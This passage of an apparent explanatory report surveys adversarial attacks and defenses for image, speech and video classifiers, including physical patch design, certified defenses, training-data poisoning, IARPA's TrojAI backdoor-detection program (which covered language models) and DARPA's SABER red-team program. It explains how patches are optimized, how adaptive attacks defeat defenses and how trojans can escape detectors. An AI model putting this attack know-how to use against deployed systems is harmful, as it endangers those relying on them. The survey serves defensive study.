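On this dataset, defenses now sacrifice less accuracy on unaltered images. RobustBench's undefended model classifies 94.78% of them correctly, compared with 87.14% for the Madry defense and 93.68% for the current leader. The loss is still substantial on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The best CIFAR-100 model in RobustBench's April 2026 listing had 75.22% accuracy on unaltered images and 42.66% robust accuracy at 8/255. Another entry, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, reached 85.21% on unaltered images but only 38.72% under attack.

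No entry on either list is newer than 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have lost interest in small photographs and moved on to other models.

These scores are upper limits, since a stronger attack can lower them. One example from the leaderboard is MeanSparse, a component that developers add to a finished, adversarially trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. Under AutoAttack, it raised the CIFAR-10 leader's score from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that used a smooth substitute for the component then cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without it. The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 network and with the CIFAR-100 leader.

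Under GARD's scoring formulas, the current RobustBench leader would pass Phase 1, meet only the DFOM target in Phase 2, and fail Phase 3. With RobustBench's undefended model (94.78% accuracy normally, 0% under attack) and the Madry defense as the baseline, the leader's DFOM is 73.71/94.78, or 0.78, and its DIBD is 73.71/44.04, or 1.67. The Phase 3 DIBD target for images would require 132% accuracy here, an instance of the flaw described earlier. GARD used other datasets and scenarios, so these scores don't show how well its teams did.

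### Outside the budget

Adversarial training searches for the worst case only among the changes that the trainer allowed, so the model learns nothing directly about any others. Larger changes of the same kind also reduce accuracy. The Madry defense's accuracy falls from over 70% to 47% when the perturbation budget rises from 0.015 to 0.031.

An attack that uses a different measure of distance can exceed the limits used in training. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, lets the attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times as much as training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner noted this weakness in 2018, and Talluri's tests under several distance measures, described earlier, found large drops in accuracy. A developer can train on several kinds of change at once, but still has to specify each kind.

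### Certified defenses

A certified defense proves a lower limit on robust accuracy that no future attack within the budget can break. The simplest proofs calculate how far an attacker could push the model's score. The linear classifier described at the start had 1,000 weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and a total of 0.8. A budget of 0.005 per input can lower that total by at most 0.5. The total stays at 0.3 or above, so the answer remains "yes".

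In a deep network, the calculation passes through many layers and the estimate grows more cautious at each one, so the final bound is usually too loose to prove anything unless the developer trains the network to keep it tight. RobustBench lists one model trained this way, from 2020. It has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven accuracy of 32.24%, so better attacks could lower its accuracy by at most 0.4 points. This training reduces its accuracy on unaltered images to 44.73%, far below the best adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack. Later certified models may have narrowed the gap.

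Randomized smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer calculation and works with any classifier. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Zhang and colleagues give 1,000 copies as a typical number, so each answer takes about 1,000 times as much computation. The developer also trains the classifier on noisy images, because it would otherwise do badly on the noisy copies.

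The vote cannot change as long as the ℓ2 size of the perturbation is below

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- p₁ is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label.
- p₂ is the probability of the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28.

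With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The formula is based on the most fragile classifier that could produce those votes, which has a flat border between the two labels. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on one side and 10% on the other, the border must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the image, a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the image halfway to the border, the winning share falls from 90% to about 74%. At the border it reaches 50%, and the vote can flip. Any other classifier with the same votes is at least as hard to fool, so the defender does not need to know what the real border looks like.

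The proof covers every attack within the radius, but a radius of 0.64 is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and an attacker who spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over them can change each by only 2.9/255. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74. In a 224-by-224 color image, spreading 0.64 evenly changes each value by less than 0.5/255.

The defender also has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If the defender accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of error, then even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the defender can conclude only that p₁ is above about 99.3%. With noise of 0.5, that limits the radius to 1.23. More copies raise the limit but take more computing time.

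The proof also doesn't show that the label is correct. A model that consistently labels a cat as a dog can have a large certified radius for "dog", so researchers count an image toward certified accuracy only if its label is both correct and stable. Rotating the picture or pasting a bright patch on it can easily exceed the radius without fooling a person, and the guarantee doesn't cover changes that large.

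Draper wanted a relation like the one between key length and security in encryption, and the radius formula is a modest version of it. Doubling the noise would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but heavier noise makes pictures harder to recognize, so the classifier's votes become less certain or simply wrong. A longer encryption key has little downside for its user by comparison. DARPA's page on GARD lists no certified results from the program's own teams, so it is hard to tell how far its funding advanced this line of work.

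## Physical patches, sound and poisoned training data

The attackers in the last section could slightly change every pixel of an image file. Someone who sticks a printed patch on a road sign controls only a small part of the picture but can make that part look like anything. GARD's plan called for tests with real objects, and with sound or video as well as images, so its teams needed defenses that also worked against obvious changes.

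### Designing a patch

A pattern computed for a single photograph usually stops working once somebody prints it and photographs it from another position. Unlike a digital attacker, an attacker who prints a pattern does not control the final pixel values, because they do not know where the camera will be, how the light will fall or exactly how the colors will come out.

Expectation over transformation (EOT), described earlier as a way to attack randomized defenses, also solves this problem. The attacker averages over possible scenes and looks for the patch p that minimizes

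average over x and t of L(f(t(x, p)), y′)

- x is a background picture.
- t pastes the patch into the picture at a random position, size and rotation. It can also vary the light.
- f is the detector, and y′ is the object that the attacker wants it to report.
- L measures how far the detector's output is from y′, so the attacker now lowers the loss.

Suppose a detector reports an object when its confidence is above 0.3, and one pattern produces a confidence of 0.9 at two meters but only 0.1 at five and ten meters, for an average of 0.37. Another pattern produces 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 at those distances, for an average of 0.43. Averaging favors the second pattern, which works at all three distances.

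Patterns that survive this process tend to be bold and colorful, which makes them easier for people to notice and perhaps for software to detect.

### The APRICOT photographs

MITRE researchers built APRICOT to measure how well such patches work outside the laboratory (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019). They made 60 patches, one round and one square for each combination of ten everyday objects and three detectors. They optimized the patches over all rotations and a range of sizes, but not over slanted views. They printed them ten inches wide on matte card and gave three to each of 20 volunteers, who were asked to photograph them with their phones in at least five public places. This produced 1,011 photographs.

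The researchers also pasted the patches digitally into other pictures. The table shows how often a patch caused its target detector to report an object where there was only a patch.

| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, printed | Any object, digital | Any object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

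Most of the attacks seem to fail once printed, but the printed patches also took up less of the picture, typically about 2%, compared with 5–25% for the digital ones. Among patches covering less than 10%, Faster R-CNN reported the intended object for 7% of the digital ones and 15% of the printed ones. Size therefore explains much of the drop for that detector, but not all of it, because small printed patches were still only about half as likely as small digital ones to make it report any object at all. The attack worked in all 11 photographs where a patch designed for Faster R-CNN covered at least 10% of the picture. That is a tiny sample, but it suggests that an attacker who can get a patch close to the camera has much better odds than the 17% average.

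Braunegg and colleagues then trained a detector to find the patches, using synthetic patches pasted onto ordinary photographs. It found 98% of the printed patches when allowed up to 100 guesses per photograph. A version trained on squares and circles of random noise did equally well, so the detector was probably responding to bright, textured shapes more than to anything specific to an attack. They warn that attackers could likely evade the detector if they had white-box access or made patches with more natural colors and textures.

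### Simulated streets and overhead images

Armory's developers tested patches in street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. As in Dynamic APRICOT, each scene had a green screen where the attacker could add a new patch. The figures below show the mean average precision of a detector of vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. Each row is based on only ten images.

| Patch | No attack | Attack | No attack, with JPEG compression | Attack, with JPEG compression |
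|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Medium | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Large | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

Compression helped slightly against small patches and did harm in the other two cases. The patches mostly made the detector report objects that weren't there, raising the number of these false detections from about one per image to between 8 and 12. The share of real objects it missed hardly changed.

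A detector that also received depth measurements did much better. Its precision fell only from 0.51 to 0.48 with the small patch and from 0.46 to 0.42 with the large one. The attacker could alter the colors but not the depth, which is realistic for a flat piece of paper but not for a solid object built to fool both sensors.

A second sensor doesn't always help, though. Armory's developers also tested a classifier that combined radar and optical images of the ground. A patch covering 5% of the image from either sensor alone cut accuracy from 58% to 0%.

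In satellite images, a 100-by-100-pixel patch reduced a detector's precision from 0.284 to 0.076, and compression raised it only to 0.092.

### Finding and removing the patch

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), which GARD funded, tries to erase the patch before the object detector receives the image. It first trains a network called a segmenter to mark every pixel that seems to belong to a patch. An attacker may be able to make the segmenter miss some of those pixels, so a second step fills in the patch's shape.

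Suppose the patch is a square of 10 by 10 pixels. The segmenter misses 15 of its 100 pixels and wrongly marks 5 outside it, for a total of 20 errors. If the defense tolerates errors of up to 20% of the patch's area, it blacks out every 10-by-10 square that differs from the marked area by 20 pixels or fewer. The real patch is one of those squares, so the defense removes all of it. This guarantee holds only if the segmenter stays within the tolerance, which has not been proven.

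Liu and colleagues compared several defenses on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using 100-by-100-pixel patches. Their adaptive attack used a smooth approximation of the step that turns the segmenter's probabilities into yes-or-no marks, much as BPDA does.

| Defense | No attack | Attack ignores defense | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| JPEG compression | 0.456 | 0.372 | 0.180 |
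| Adversarial training | 0.402 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Segment and Complete | 0.490 | 0.450 | 0.440 |

JPEG compression worked well only against attackers who didn't account for it. Segment and Complete performed almost as well against adaptive attackers as against non-adaptive ones, mostly because its segmenter was adversarially trained. Without that training or the shape-filling step, precision under the adaptive attack was 0.187. Adversarial training raised it to 0.405, and shape filling provided the rest of the improvement.

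These figures give a DFOM of 0.86 and a DIBD of 7 if precision replaces accuracy and adversarial training is the baseline. Those scores would meet GARD's Phase 2 targets for images and, in Phase 3, miss only the DFOM target of 0.95.

Liu and colleagues report that the defense cut the attack success rate on real photographs from APRICOT from 7.97% to 2.17%. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the test set had only 138 photographs, so the number of successful attacks fell from 11 to 3, and because they had trained the segmenter on the rest of APRICOT.

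A later independent test contradicts the adaptive result. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defenses on person detection and found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed Segment and Complete. The two teams used different images and patches, so the original figures may be correct for the attack Liu's team tried.

Some patches defeated Segment and Complete without being adapted to it. Against one set of natural-looking patches, average precision was 73.48% without the defense and 73.47% with it. Against a pattern meant for clothing, average precision with the defense was 4%, but retraining the segmenter on a wider range of patches raised this to 71%, even though the new training set did not include that pattern. The original segmenter had apparently learned to recognize too narrow a range of patches. Retraining helps against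 existing patterns, but an adaptive attacker can keep looking for new ones.

Zheng and colleagues found that a defense called PAD resisted attacks better. They attribute this to its large, complex segmentation model, which makes the attack's gradients hard to optimize. They give a similar explanation for DIFFender, which relies on a random image generator. These explanations call for caution, because many of the failed defenses described in the last section also made gradients hard to use. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it often mistook people for patches.

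Those physical tests used 30 printed patches and 540 phone photos, taken at different angles and in different light, from up to nine meters away. The attacks weakened with distance. Defenses did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on, where an attacker would most want a patch to work.

### Masking the image, with a proof

PatchCleanser does not need to find the patch. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, assume a single square patch no larger than a stated size, with any content and in any position. They slide a blank mask over the image in steps, so that at least one position hides the patch completely. This requires

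mask width = patch width + step − 1

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch covering 2% is 32 pixels wide. With steps of 33 pixels, the mask must be 64 pixels wide, and 36 positions cover the whole image. The defense then works as follows:

1. It classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority answer, leaves it in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If all 36 new answers agree, it returns the minority answer.
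3. If no minority answer passes, it returns the majority answer.

Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes the classifier read a speed limit. The classifier answers "stop" with the two of the 36 masks that hide the patch, and "speed limit" with the other 34. The defense keeps one of the two masks in place and adds each of the others in turn. The patch stays hidden, so the classifier answers "stop" every time, and the defense returns that answer.

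The defense still rejects the wrong answer if an attacker instead tries to make it the minority one. The mask that produced the wrong answer did not hide the patch, so one of the second masks will. That second mask gives "stop", and the disagreement triggers the rejection.

The argument assumes that the classifier labels the unpatched image correctly under every pair of masks. The defender can check all 666 pairs, including those where both masks are in the same place. If the classifier is correct on all of them, no patch within the assumed size can change the answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defense.

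With its best classifier, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defense. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below the undefended classifier's. It took about 0.67 seconds to process each image.

The guarantee weakens when the attacker can use a larger patch or more than one. Certified accuracy falls to 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of the image. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image, but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover patches larger than the defender assumed.

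*CertMask* (2025) presents a newer masking defense and still uses PatchCleanser as its state-of-the-art comparison. Other researchers prove only that their system will detect a harmful patch, which is easier but lets an attacker trigger alarms at will. HiCert, the method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), certified 72.7% and 74.7% of ImageNet images on two networks against a patch covering 2% of the image.

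Good results on ImageNet did not carry over to traffic signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images with one network and 4.8% with another. Its proof was valid, but it applied to few images because the networks misread partly covered signs. Training the networks on masked images raised the figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. The test used 2,000 images and one training run per setting, but gains of more than 50 points are too large to be chance.

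Certified defenses for object detectors are less advanced. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with a single patch, two certified detectors scored around 70% average precision, while the best uncertified defenses scored about 87%. The tests used patches that were not tailored to the defenses, so they did not measure the certified methods' main advantage.

### Speech and video

Armory's published results for sound and video cover only simple compression, not the GARD teams' own defenses. The speech results fall far short of DARPA's targets.

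The speech scenario measures word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The attacker's noise must be at least 20 decibels quieter than the speech, so it has at most a hundredth of the power. At that limit, PGD raised the error rate from 10% to 46%. With MP3 compression as a defense, the error rate was higher both under attack (53%) and without one (13%). The DFOM is about −0.19, which means the system performed better undefended.

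Armory's developers tested a video model that recognizes human actions. It was right on 92% of ordinary clips. A patch covering 10% of each frame cut its accuracy to 2%, or 1% with video compression. In a separate test on tracking pedestrians, a patch reduced the average overlap between predicted and true positions from 0.59 to 0.18, and compression made no difference.

One video result came close to a GARD target. Against an attack that makes very faint changes to selected frames, compression raised accuracy from 0% to 81%, a DFOM of 0.88. When the attacker could make changes almost four times as large, accuracy with compression was 23%, a DFOM of 0.25. The developers do not state whether the attack took the compression into account.

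### Limiting the effect of poisoned data

Poisoning requires a different kind of defense because the model is already damaged when an input arrives. One approach limits each training example's influence. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example, so adding a poisoned example changes at most one model.

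Suppose 50 models vote on a traffic sign, with 30 for "stop", 18 for "speed limit" and 2 for other signs. In the worst case, each poisoned example added to the training data turns one "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap of 12 by two. After five such examples, "stop" still wins by 25 to 23, but a sixth produces a tie. The developer can therefore guarantee this answer against up to five added examples, whatever they contain. Altering an existing example can affect two models, because the altered version may belong in a different part of the training data.

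The guarantee covers too few poisoned examples for many realistic attacks. Armory's poisoning scenario uses a German traffic-sign dataset with nearly 40,000 training images in 43 classes, and the smallest amount of poisoned data is 1% of the training set, or about 400 images. To guarantee an answer against 400 added examples, the developer would need at least 801 models that all agreed. Each would train on fewer than 50 images, or little more than one per class. Voting is more useful when the attacker can insert only a few examples.

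Armory's developers planned to test two other defenses, which try to identify poisoned examples by their unusual effect inside the network. The published guide still lists the results for this scenario as "to be added".

### TrojAI and hidden triggers

Voting requires control over training, which an organization that downloads a finished model does not have. For this situation, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, began the TrojAI program in 2020. It tested whether software could detect a backdoor, called a trojan in the program, planted in a trained model. In 2022 IARPA extended the program to cover more kinds of model and to include removing trojans.

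Several research teams built detectors, and separate teams from NIST, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and other institutions tested them on models that the detector teams could not see. NIST published a leaderboard. The models included image classifiers, text classifiers, game-playing agents and, later, large language models.

The detectors used two main methods, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the tester had similar models for comparison, but the signs of a trojan became too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that sets off the hidden behavior. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it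 arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

For an image model, trigger inversion is much the same calculation as designing an adversarial patch, so it can find a pattern that works even when nobody planted one. This happens because models learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and note that attackers may be able to exploit them too. Finding one reveals a real weakness in the model but doesn't show that anyone tampered with it.

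Keeping the test models secret stops developers from tuning a detector to them. An adaptive test also needs an attacker who studies a particular detector and plants a trojan designed to escape it. In their summary of the program's findings, Reese and colleagues do not claim that any detector withstood such an attacker. They also report that a method developed for one kind of model often failed on another, so even a good score against ordinary trojans would apply to a narrow range of systems.

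Removing a trojan without damaging the model remains unsolved. The program's methods reduced the threat, but a defender could not be sure the model was clean afterward. Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, where the trigger might be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. A search for a small patch of pixels covers a limited area, but they consider the equivalent search through possible texts computationally infeasible.

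## Military testing after GARD

Because DARPA had classed GARD as basic research, the program did not test attacks on any military system before it ended in 2024. DARPA passed some of the results to the Pentagon and a year later announced a program to test attacks on working vehicles and drones.

### What the Pentagon received

GARD's results went to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon formed in 2022 to speed up the use of AI across the Defense Department. Matt Turek announced the transfer in March 2024, saying that DARPA had provided "some of those tools and capabilities" and that the office could customize the open-source tools for military needs, DefenseScoop reported. He explained that DARPA's research comes early in a technology's development, so it helps to have a central office that can pass the results on to the armed services.

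Turek did not name any military system that uses a GARD defense. The clearest public evidence of use is for GARD's test software, some of which the Pentagon's JATIC project has adopted. The Pentagon's operational test office also posted DARPA's list of GARD tools on its website in May 2022. Testers can use an attack library as soon as they have a model to run it on. Defenses are harder to hand over because GARD's teams developed them without military data, and someone would have to retrain and retest them for each new system.

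### The case against laboratory results

DARPA's next program in this area is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), led by Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, the program will build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. When a bidder asked whether SABER also covered defense, DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it "is not interested in defense". The red team will share its findings with the developers of the systems it attacks, but the program does not include making those systems more robust.

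DARPA explains the reasoning behind this in its call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). Most researchers give their attacker the model's weights and direct control of its input, which skips two difficult steps. An enemy would have to obtain the weights and then get the altered input in front of a moving sensor, at an unknown angle and in uncontrolled light and weather, and could fail at either step. DARPA concluded that earlier research "gives a large upper bound on the effectiveness of AI attack effects", and that nobody knows whether real attacks come close to it. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) makes the same point to a general audience.

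The second step is certainly a real obstacle, since the APRICOT patches worked much less often once printed.

But a laboratory result is an upper bound on the damage an enemy could do only under certain conditions. If an attacker loses some knowledge of the model or some control over its input, and nothing else changes, the best available attack cannot become stronger. However, a published result comes from one particular attack, which may be far weaker than the best, as it was for all thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested. A skilled enemy with less access could therefore do more damage than the published result suggests.

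The bound also applies only to the kind of attack the researchers tried. In slides for prospective bidders, which share the solicitation's title, Bastian (2025) marked eight points where an enemy could interfere with an AI-enabled drone. One of them covers patches and hidden triggers. An enemy could also tamper with a sensor, corrupt data on its way to the model, poison a training database or edit the weights. Bastian complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected the rest of the system.

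Laboratory results overstate the danger if researchers give attackers too much access, but may understate it if researchers study only one of eight points of entry. DARPA's upper-bound argument is therefore sound for a given attack through a given route, but it doesn't set a limit on the total harm an enemy could do.

### When the attacker steals the weights

Another reply to the argument is that DARPA's rules for SABER allow the red team to steal a model's weights by hacking and use them to improve later attacks. A red team that breaks into a vehicle's computer and copies the model has the same knowledge as a laboratory attacker who is given the weights. It can then compute gradients and design a patch for that exact model.

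White-box testing is still useful on this view because it estimates the damage once the weights have leaked. It does not estimate how likely a leak is or what resources the enemy would need to cause one, but an exercise like SABER could help to estimate both.

Suppose an autonomous vehicle averages 20 mph. An attacker without the model's weights can slow it to 16 mph, and one with the weights can slow it to 8 mph. If there is a 25% chance that the enemy obtains the weights, the expected speed under attack is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 16 = 14 mph. This average is misleading for a fleet, because if 100 vehicles run the same model, one stolen copy exposes all of them. The enemy could slow vehicles only to 16 mph until it stole the weights, and then could possibly slow all 100 to 8 mph. Retraining the model might not solve the problem, because attacks often transfer between models.

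The red team may use its access to alter weights or sensor data so that the AI steers the vehicle wrongly, but DARPA doesn't allow it to take over the steering directly or attack the operators' command systems. A real enemy would choose whichever method was easiest, so SABER can estimate the risk that AI adds to a vehicle but not the vehicle's total risk from hacking and jamming.

### The ground vehicle and the drone

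SABER's plan has two exercises of nine months each. The details below come from the solicitation and Bastian's slides.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Task | Drive across terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Lower the mission success rate |
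| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical, possibly thermal |
| Light | Ambient light and the vehicle's own | Ambient light only |
| Directions of approach | Predictable paths | Any direction |

The direction of approach matters for a physical attack. Someone who knows which track a vehicle will use can put a patch beside the track and predict roughly how the patch will appear on camera. A drone may approach from anywhere, so its camera may never get a good view of the patch. However, the ground vehicle has more kinds of sensors, and DARPA told bidders that the red team would have to consider effects on several of them. A flat patch that fools a camera may have little effect on a lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

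One bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's program for off-road autonomy, and the agency did not correct this in its answer. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a RACER demonstration at Fort Knox in which four vehicles scouted terrain together. They moved and detected targets on their own, but a person had to approve every simulated shot. DARPA intends SABER's assessment to cover a human supervisor's decisions as well as the machine's performance, so an attack could count as effective because it misleads the supervisor.

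The AI in the drone exercise is itself a protective measure. Bastian explained that developers were adding autonomy so that a drone could finish its mission after an enemy jammed its link to the operator. An enemy who can also deceive the AI would defeat that protection.

Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing methods, to set a baseline. It then has months to study the results and prepare new attacks. This is much closer to adaptive testing than GARD's approach of using only published attacks, because the attackers can redesign their methods around a particular system after seeing it operate.

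The attacks can combine physical objects, hacking, electronic warfare and adversarial examples. For example, a contractor might develop a glare-free printing material so that a patch keeps its colors in sunlight. In another of DARPA's examples, the red team breaks into the retraining database and poisons it so that the model fails in one kind of environment but still does well on test ranges. The developers' ordinary tests would not detect the problem. DARPA promised to test some poisoned data pipelines but did not guarantee that the developers would train on the poisoned data in the exercise.

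It is less clear whether the exercises will test any defenses against adversarial examples. When a bidder asked whether the target systems would have active countermeasures, DARPA said only that the experiments would examine how stealthy the attacks were. If the vehicle and drone have no such defenses, SABER may show that they are vulnerable without showing whether anything developed under GARD would have helped.

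SABER also divides the work differently from GARD. Contractors supply techniques, and one of them combines these into a toolkit. A government team then designs the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the results. In GARD, separate organizations built the defenses and tested them, whereas SABER's government team is part of the red team whose effectiveness it measures. That gives the team some incentive to set a low baseline, although DARPA could check for this.

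SABER covers discriminative models, which interpret data such as camera images, and excludes generative models, including language models. DARPA chose this limit because it expected discriminative models to be widely used in near-term military systems. Bastian also told SIGNAL Media that industry was already attacking language models to find their weaknesses but paid little attention to older kinds of machine learning on the battlefield. Civilian government institutes have tested language models too, but SABER will not provide evidence about military systems that use them to plan missions or summarize intelligence.

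### What the red team will know

DARPA's public statements about access are hard to reconcile. It wrote in the original solicitation of March 12, 2025 that the red team would get no database credentials and that "no model weights will be disseminated prior to attack". When a bidder asked about access levels, DARPA promised in the March 31 FAQ that there would be experiments with white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box attackers. Gray-box usually means partial knowledge. DARPA did not define hidden-box, but the bidder had asked about "no box", so it probably means an attacker who cannot even query the model.

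The red team might receive nothing at first and become a white-box attacker only if it steals the weights. DARPA supports this reading elsewhere in the FAQ, where it tells bidders that they must gain access as part of the attack. But it also wrote that it would provide "different amounts" of information to examine the effect of different access levels, which suggests that the organizers will hand over the weights in some runs. DARPA updated the solicitation twice in April 2025, according to GovernmentContracts (2025), so the March wording may not be its final position.

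The experiment would be better if the organizers gave the red team the weights in some runs. If the red team can get them only by theft and the theft fails, the organizers have no white-box result and cannot tell how much the weights would have helped. In the invented example above, the vehicle averaged 16 mph against an attacker without the weights and 8 mph against one with them, so secrecy let it travel 8 mph faster. Measuring this difference requires runs with and without the weights under otherwise similar conditions, and would quantify the gap between the laboratory bound and practice.

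### How SABER scores an attack

GARD's scores measured how much accuracy a defense restored. SABER's score measures the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

- P is the target's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack.
- T is the time needed to generate and deliver the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- C is its cost, also on a scale from 0 to 1.
- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in the exercise.

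The red team wants all three quantities to be low. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 mph to 8 mph, so P = 0.4. The attack takes half the maximum time (T = 0.5) and costs 30% of the maximum (C = 0.3). With equal weights, the average of the three is 0.4, so R = 1/0.4 = 2.5.

DARPA's targets are scores 10% above the baseline in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth. If the baseline is 2.5, the final target is 3.5. To reach it with time and cost unchanged, the red team would have to reduce P to about 0.06 by slowing the vehicle to little more than 1 mph. The red team could also reach the target by working faster and more cheaply. An attack with P = 0.5, T = 0.2 and C = 0.15 scores 3.53, although it leaves the vehicle moving at 10 mph instead of 8. A rising score is therefore not evidence of greater damage, though the faster, cheaper attack may be better in wartime, when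 speed and cost matter.

Worse, equal weights would score doing nothing above an attack that cuts the vehicle's speed by 60%. Doing nothing leaves performance unchanged (P = 1) and takes no time or money (T = 0 and C = 0), so it scores 1/(1/3) = 3, compared with 2.5 for the attack. Giving performance much more weight than time and cost fixes this. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the attack still scores 2.5, but doing nothing scores only 1.25. DARPA left the weights open so that they could suit each exercise, and anyone reading a SABER score would need to know them.

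The slides contain two definitions of P for the drone. Bastian's general definition is N/B, where B is performance without an attack and N is performance under attack. In his table for the drone exercise, however, B is the mission success rate and N is the mission *failure* rate. Suppose the drone completes 80% of its missions normally and 20% under attack. The general definition gives P = 20/80 = 0.25. Using the failure rate under attack, which is 80%, gives P = 80/80 = 1, which would wrongly indicate that the attack had no effect. The solicitation supports the general definition, because its P compares the same performance measure with and without an attack and lies between 0 and 1. The slides probably list the failure rate because the red team wants to increase it.

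Bastian also calls 1/R "a proxy measure for operational security risk". This seems backward, because a more effective attack that raises R from 2.5 to 3.5 would lower 1/R from 0.4 to 0.29. R itself would be a more natural proxy, though it would partly reflect the red team's skill. As in tests of digital defenses, a low R could mean that the drone is robust or that the attackers were not very good.

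### Contracts and schedule

Three SABER contracts have become public in 2026, worth up to about $12.6 million in total:

- BAE Systems received $3,888,370 on February 1, according to an award notice in SAM Daily (2026).
- Lockheed Martin's contract, worth up to $4,699,075, runs from February 1, 2026, to January 31, 2028. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) records 51 bids.
- Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract for $4 million in May. It leads the development of physical-world attacks and is working with Scientific Systems Company, which specializes in autonomous systems.

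*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that more contracts may follow. DARPA asked contractors for tools to attack AI systems, although that title and parts of Kitware's announcement make the work sound defensive.

The agency had told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025, so the February contracts suggest a delay of about three months. If February was the first month of the 24-month schedule, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise runs from March to November 2027. On that timetable, the red team should already have completed its baseline experiment and one more.

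DARPA has not published any results from SABER, and it may never release much detail. It expected the contractors to work at classification levels up to SECRET, and participants in the exercises need a clearance. DARPA classes SABER as "non-fundamental" research, so contractors must get its approval before they publish anything. The guide to what is classified is available only to eligible organizations that ask for it.

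This secrecy makes sense because an enemy could use a published method for stopping an American drone. But outsiders won't be able to check the attacks or improve weak ones, as researchers did for many of the defenses described earlier. If DARPA announces that a drone withstood its red team, the public will have to trust that the red team was competent. GARD didn't fully solve this problem either, because its official scores never appeared, but its teams could publish their methods for others to attack.

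### What the test guidance requires

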